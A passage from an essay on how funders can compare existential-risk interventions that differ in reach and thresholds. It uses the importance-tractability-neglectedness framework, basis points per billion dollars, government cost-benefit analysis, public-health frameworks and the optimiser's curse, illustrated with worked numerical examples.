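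Funding from one or two donors is just as fragile, because they may change their priorities or lose their fortunes. A funder can reduce this risk by giving several years of funding at once, or by helping a project move into a larger institution once it has proved useful. The move would expose the project to dilution and political reversal, but without it the project might close.

Some projects avoid the worst of both problems. The Global Priorities Project recommends international planning exercises for severe engineered pandemics, since most existing plans deal with modest outbreaks in a single country. Such an exercise addresses one danger and involves perhaps a few hundred officials. It would also give them practice working with their counterparts abroad, which would be useful even if the next pandemic were natural.

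## How can measures with different reach be compared?

A funder may have to choose between a planning exercise for a few hundred officials, lamps for thousands of buildings and a refuge for a hundred people. Most methods for comparing such measures work best when each extra dollar does a little more good, which isn't true of a measure that must pass a threshold or reach nearly everyone to work.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

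The best-known method multiplies three quantities. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives careers advice, defines them roughly as follows:

- Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets.

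Suppose that solving a problem would lower existential risk by 100 basis points, or one percentage point, and that doubling its current funding of $50 million a year would solve 10 per cent of it. An extra $1 million is a 2 per cent increase, so it would solve about 0.2 per cent of the problem and lower the risk by about 0.2 basis points. If the problem already got $500 million a year, the same grant would achieve a tenth as much.

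80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources does about as much good as the last. It accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but doubts that this is common for whole problems.

Air-cleaning lamps don't fit this pattern, because the lamps that bring coverage close to the threshold do much more to stop a pandemic than the first ones installed. Lamps are most neglected when there are none, so an evaluator who relies on neglectedness will rate them highest at the wrong time.

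In a summation case, neglectedness may not matter. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden. Each ton costs about the same to haul away, however much has already gone. Making accident-prone laboratories safer is similar if the total risk is low and the laboratories are equally dangerous. The evaluator can then ask what share of the problem each dollar solves.

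The method also depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries of the problem. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (back-of-the-envelope calculations) gives the example of improving how institutions make decisions. An evaluator can easily count the benefits of making every important institution wiser, but count only the few people who describe their work in those terms. This exaggerates both how much the work could achieve and how neglected it is.

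Lizka also shows how a wider goal can make the same grant look better. Suppose a project will vaccinate 100 people, and an evaluator redefines the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold, and it still receives hardly any money. Many evaluators assume that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, so they lower their tractability estimate by at most that factor. The project now looks ten times better, although it will vaccinate the same 100 people. Measures with a wide intended reach are particularly prone to this error, because they may be meant to cover far more people than they can.

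Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer too. In an example from *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles you get. You have a 0.1 per cent chance of solving the first, which pays $1,000, and a 99 per cent chance of solving the second, which pays $1. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about 50 per cent) suggests an expected reward of about $250. The true figure is about $1, because the valuable puzzle is the one you almost certainly can't solve. A pause in AI development might present the same problem, if it would be most valuable in a world where rival states distrust each other too much to agree to it.

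### Basis points per billion dollars

Evaluators can instead estimate directly how much each project would lower the risk, then divide that reduction by the project's cost. A convenient unit is basis points of risk reduction per billion dollars.

Suppose two projects aim to reduce the same 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. A wide programme costs $1 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of reaching its threshold, which would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Its expected reduction is 30 per cent of 50 basis points, or 15 basis points. A small project costs $50 million and lowers the risk by 2 basis points. It cannot grow, perhaps because only one laboratory has the necessary skills.

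| | Wide programme | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Basis points per billion dollars | 15 | 40 |
| Basis points if the funder has $1 billion for one of them | 15 | 2 |
| Basis points if the funder has $50 million | 0 | 2 |

The small project is much better per dollar. But a funder with $1 billion who can fund only one should choose the wide programme, because 15 basis points are better than 2. With $50 million, the small project is the only useful choice, since a twentieth of the wide programme would achieve nothing.

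The ratio misleads the richer funder because it doesn't account for the rest of the money. Choosing the small project leaves $950 million. The small project is the better start if that money could buy more than 13 basis points elsewhere, or about 14 per billion dollars, but the wide programme is better if the money would go unspent.

With $1.05 billion, the funder could pay for both, and the expected reduction in risk would be 16.7 basis points, slightly less than the 17 from adding their separate effects. This assumes that the small project removes 2 per cent of whatever risk remains, which is 2 basis points if the wide programme fails but only 1 if it succeeds.

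A small funder could also join others in paying for the wide programme. If the others have already promised $950 million, the last $50 million secures all 15 basis points, or 300 per billion dollars. More generally, let p be the chance that the $50 million will decide whether the programme goes ahead. The money does more in the wide programme than in the small project if 15p is greater than 2, that is, if p is above about 13 per cent.

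Twenty funders who each gave $50 million could all say that the programme would have collapsed without them. If each claimed 15 basis points of risk reduction, they would together claim 300, three times the entire risk. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests dividing each claim by the number of people needed, which would give each funder 0.75 basis points. This is a sensible way to share credit afterwards, but a funder deciding whether to give needs an estimate of p.

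### What is a good price for a basis point?

NunoSempere lists several widely differing answers. Linch, a forum user, suggested $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about the grants available. This is 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, so both of the invented projects would easily qualify. Another figure, from Open Philanthropy, was $20 billion per basis point.

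These figures measure different things. The $20 billion seems to be what a funder could pay and still do more good than with ordinary work on global development. Someone who has already decided to reduce existential risk should look for the cheapest way to do it. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. Even if a pair is worth at least $6,000 to its owner, it would be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

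NunoSempere also calculates a price that any funder in the field should be happy to pay. Dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk gives about $5.4 million per basis point. A price above about $3 billion per basis point suggests gross inefficiency, because even an enormous worldwide effort could not remove the risk at that price. The invented projects, at $67 million and $25 million per basis point, fall between these limits, and most real proposals probably would too. The limits are useful mainly for quick decisions about extreme cases.

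A fixed price can also undervalue the early stages of a wide programme, which may remove no risk by themselves but be essential to the later stages.

### If nobody knows where the threshold is

More money may not raise the wide programme's 30 per cent chance of success if that is the chance that a parliament passes a law. But it can if the uncertainty is about how much coverage the programme needs.

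Cotton-Barratt analyses problems that stay entirely unsolved until people have put in enough resources, and are then solved completely. If nobody knows how much is enough, each addition within the uncertain range has some chance of solving the problem, so the expected benefit rises smoothly.

Suppose that the wide programme's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent coverage. Each percentage point gained in that range then carries one fortieth of the total benefit of 50 basis points, or 1.25 basis points. At a coverage of C per cent within the range, the chance of having passed the threshold is

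(C − 40) / 40

| Coverage (per cent) | Chance of having passed the threshold (per cent) | Expected risk reduction (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 52 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 50 |

Coverage of 52 per cent gives the original 30 per cent chance. If $1 billion buys this much and every point costs the same, each point costs about $19 million. The first 40 points then cost $770 million and achieve nothing by themselves. Going from 52 to 80 per cent would cost a further $540 million and add 35 basis points, or 65 per billion dollars. This is more than the small project's 40 and over four times the figure for the first billion. A funder who stopped at $1 billion would therefore miss most of the gain.

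A small grant can also be worthwhile. If coverage is already 50 per cent, $50 million raises it by 2.6 percentage points and is worth about 3.3 basis points, more than the small project. If coverage is only 20 per cent, the same grant has no effect unless others bring the total past 40 per cent.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, an uncertain threshold ruined cooperation because each player received only a small part of the value of each extra chip they contributed. A funder who counts everybody's benefit doesn't have this problem, and can reasonably pay for partial progress. However, it may be impossible to tell when a programme has passed its threshold. If the danger is a pandemic that hasn't happened yet, the funder may have to fund deployment up to 80 per cent to be sure of passing it.

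For research, even the order of magnitude may be unknown. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating each doubling of the required effort as about equally likely over a wide range. If the problem could take anything from x to y dollars, the chance of solving it with z dollars is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose that a solution would remove 50 basis points of risk and could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion. If the world would otherwise spend $1 billion, an extra $50 million raises the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points and so removes an expected 0.3 basis points of risk. If the world would otherwise spend only $100 million, the same extra money removes an expected 2.2 basis points. Neglectedness matters a great deal, as in the first method, even though the problem is all-or-nothing. This is one reason to accept logarithmic returns as a first approximation for research, as Cotton-Barratt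 recommends.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* concludes from the same model that greater uncertainty makes a given contribution less likely to be decisive. If the possible cost ranged only from $500 million to $2 billion, adding $50 million to $1 billion would be worth 1.8 basis points instead of 0.3. Someone who is sure that a problem needs "one more push" may therefore greatly overestimate what the push would achieve.

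### What would a government pay?

Governments already compare safety measures by putting a price on small reductions in people's risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They think a set of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

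Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. If it arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today. The measures therefore pass the test, and with less cautious assumptions their benefits are over 20 times their costs.

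Most of the funders in NunoSempere's list would consider these measures very poor value at $40 billion per basis point. A government can justify that price because it has far more money and wants to save its citizens' lives, whatever happens to later generations. Some measures that are too expensive for philanthropists may therefore be good investments for states. The comparison is only approximate, because a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would not necessarily be existential.

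National cost-benefit analysis can seriously undervalue measures with a wide reach, because each government may count only the benefits to its own people. On these figures, the United States could justify spending up to about $65 billion per basis point of risk reduction, but a country of 5 million people could justify only about $1 billion. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. A government also has to multiply the benefit of a weakest-link measure by the chance that other countries will adopt it.

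Refuges do poorly on this test because they save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens are willing to pay to benefit future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

They also argue that many measures make one another less valuable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only a further 0.25. The same is true of the three layers of defence, so an evaluator can't just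 add up the basis points of risk that each project would remove alone.

Measures that share a threshold, such as cleaner air and masks, can be worth more together than separately, so an evaluator judging each alone might wrongly reject both.

### Two methods from public health

Public health workers often have to judge whether a programme that works in a trial will work across a population. One framework for this is RE-AIM, named after the initials of its five factors. *Exploring the Integration of Consumer Activity Trackers* defines reach as the number, proportion and representativeness of the people who take part. Effectiveness is what the programme does for them, including any harm. Adoption is the equivalent of reach for organisations. Implementation is how staff deliver the programme, and maintenance is whether it lasts.

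Some evaluators report the five factors side by side, while *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women* describes a programme's impact as the product of their interaction. Multiplying them is a stylised way to estimate what germicidal lamps might achieve:

| Factor | Meaning for lamps | Value (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Transmission that happens in suitable buildings | 80 |
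| Adoption | Suitable buildings that install lamps | 60 |
| Implementation | Lamps placed correctly and switched on | 75 |
| Maintenance | Lamps still working after ten years | 80 |
| Effectiveness | Transmission blocked near a working lamp | 80 |

Every figure in the table is at least 60 per cent, but multiplied together they come to 23 per cent, just short of the 26 per cent of transmission that must be blocked to stop an influenza-like virus with an R₀ of 1.35. If better maintenance kept 95 per cent of the lamps working, they would block 27 per cent and the virus would die out. A grant for replacing old lamps could therefore achieve more than a grant for a brighter model.

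For existential risk, a coverage curve must still convert the product of the factors into a change in risk. The factors may also influence one another. For example, organisations that adopt a measure reluctantly may implement it badly.

RE-AIM's attention to representativeness is also useful for assessing measures against existential risk. *Test@work* points out that an intervention can be disproportionately effective in a carefully chosen group, and the cautious laboratories that adopt a safety rule first may be such a group.

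The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's 1985 comparison of two ways to prevent disease is also useful here. Doctors can find and treat people at high risk, or a society can try to lower everyone's risk a little. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose favoured the second approach because the many people at low risk may account for more cases than the few at high risk.

Suppose that 500 people in a town have a 10 per cent risk of a disease and the other 9,500 have a 2 per cent risk. The high-risk group will have 50 cases and the rest 190. Halving the high-risk group's risk prevents 25 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth prevents 48. But the risk to each lower-risk resident falls only from 2 to 1.6 per cent, so 250 of these residents must take part to prevent one case. Rose drew attention to this problem, now known as the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation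 and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that the paradox can weaken public support for wide measures and make targeted ones more attractive.

The better strategy depends on where the cases arise. If the 9,500 people outside the high-risk group had a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the town would have about 60 cases, about 50 of them in the high-risk group. Treating that group would still prevent 25 cases, while the measure for everyone would prevent 12. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* makes the same point about real diseases.

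For extinction risk, the question becomes where a catastrophe would start, as it was for the twenty laboratories. But there is no test for would-be terrorists comparable to the blood pressure readings doctors use to identify high-risk patients. Rose also warned that a measure for everyone exposes everyone to its side effects, which is a major worry for universal surveillance, though a minor one for air filters.

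An important limit of the analogy is that preventing half the cases of a disease is always worth half as much as preventing them all, whereas protecting half the world from a pathogen may or may not prevent extinction. An evaluator therefore still needs to know the aggregation function.

### Invented inputs

All these methods use numbers that nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world. They suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which explains the claim but provides no evidence for it. NunoSempere's estimate of what AI safety research costs per basis point runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, so the highest figure is almost 700 times the lowest.

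A funder can test a decision by working out how wrong an input would have to be to change it. If a funder can spend $1 billion on only one of the two invented projects, the wide programme is better as long as its chance of success is above 4 per cent. The guess of 30 per cent could therefore be seven times too high without changing the choice. But to match the small project per dollar, the programme would need an 80 per cent chance of success.

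Another approach is to estimate the benefits of measures from disasters that have already happened. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. This argument still requires an estimate of how well the measures would work, but not of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

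Evaluators can also track a grant's intermediate outcomes, since nobody can observe a fall in existential risk from 1.00 to 0.99 per cent. NunoSempere recommends this and gives research papers and policy work as examples. For many measures that need wide deployment, coverage is a better choice. For example, an inspector can count how many DNA suppliers refuse a test order.

### The optimiser's curse

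When people rank measures by estimated value and pick the highest, it probably came first partly because somebody overestimated it, even if all the estimates were made honestly. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it is worst when the estimates are very uncertain.

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a researcher who ranked 100 threats to humanity. Threats ten times as dangerous were about ten times rarer, and the researcher's estimate of each threat fell within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68 per cent of the time. The top-ranked threat was typically about 60,000 times less likely than the researcher estimated. When the researcher ranked only ten threats, the top one was typically overestimated about a thousandfold.

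titotal also compared 50 well-understood threats with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates were much less accurate. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI was 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so titotal suggests that a correction for the curse could in principle reverse their order.

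The curse is real, but 50,000 isn't a reliable estimate of its size. Commenters objected that the assumptions determine the result, and the mathematics supports them. In titotal's main simulation, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 0.1 per cent. Nobody could overestimate a threat with a true probability of 1 per cent by more than a factor of 100. Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the simulated researcher never learns from evidence, and argued that several people identified the danger from AI independently before anyone ranked it. titotal acknowledges that the model is hard to check and that the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

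The curse affects choices between projects as well as threats. Suppose that a typical project achieves 4 basis points per billion dollars. One way to correct an estimate is to move it towards this typical value:

corrected value = typical value × (estimate / typical value)^w

where w = s² / (s² + e²). Here s is how much projects really differ and e is the usual error in the estimates, both in orders of magnitude. The formula assumes that both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

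Let s be 0.5, so most projects are within a factor of about three of the typical one. If the small project's estimate of 40 is a rough guess, with an e of 1, then w is 0.2 and the corrected value is about 6. If the wide programme's estimate of 15 is based on better evidence, with an e of 0.25, then w is 0.8 and the corrected value is about 12. After the correction, the wide programme is better even per dollar. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction lowers the high ones but doesn't change the order.

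### How much should small probabilities count?

The $1 billion programme has a 0.15 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it will almost certainly not prevent one. Someone who cares only about expected value doesn't mind this, but others would rather pay for something that is nearly certain to help, such as bed nets.

One way to model this preference is to give a chance of p a weight smaller than p, such as p^1.2. The wide programme then loses almost three-quarters of its value. But the result also depends on how funders divide the programme. If twenty funders each pay for a twentieth of it and each counts only a twentieth of its chance of success, the remaining value falls by almost half, although the programme is the same. Evaluators who want to allow for this preference should therefore apply the weighting to the whole programme, not to each grant.

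Dislike of doing harm is easier to defend. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 basis points and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 6. On average, it would lower the risk by 3.2 basis points. A funder who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would still reject it, because the weighted harm of 5.4 exceeds the expected benefit of 5. Campaigns that draw attention to a dangerous technology may be projects of this kind, but telescopes and air filters probably aren't.

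Another attitude is to give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. This favours work on existential risk over most other causes, and refuges in particular. Reasonable people disagree about all three attitudes, so it is better to show how each affects the ranking than to build one into the numbers without saying so.

### Questions to ask, in order

An evaluator can avoid many of these mistakes by leaving the cost-effectiveness ratio until late in the process:

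1. Which outcome is the measure meant to prevent: human extinction, any existential catastrophe, or the deaths of billions?
2. Who has to act, what is the right unit for counting them, and what share of them does the measure cover now?
3. How does the remaining risk change as coverage rises, and how sure is anyone about the position of a threshold?
4. How far would this grant move coverage, together with what others are likely to contribute?
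5. Are the actors it would cover the ones who create the danger, and will they still be using the measure in ten years?
6. Could the measure increase some other risk, or make other measures more or less useful?
7. How many basis points would the grant remove, and what could the same money, including any left over, achieve elsewhere?
8. Which input is the weakest guess, and how wrong would it have to be to change the decision?
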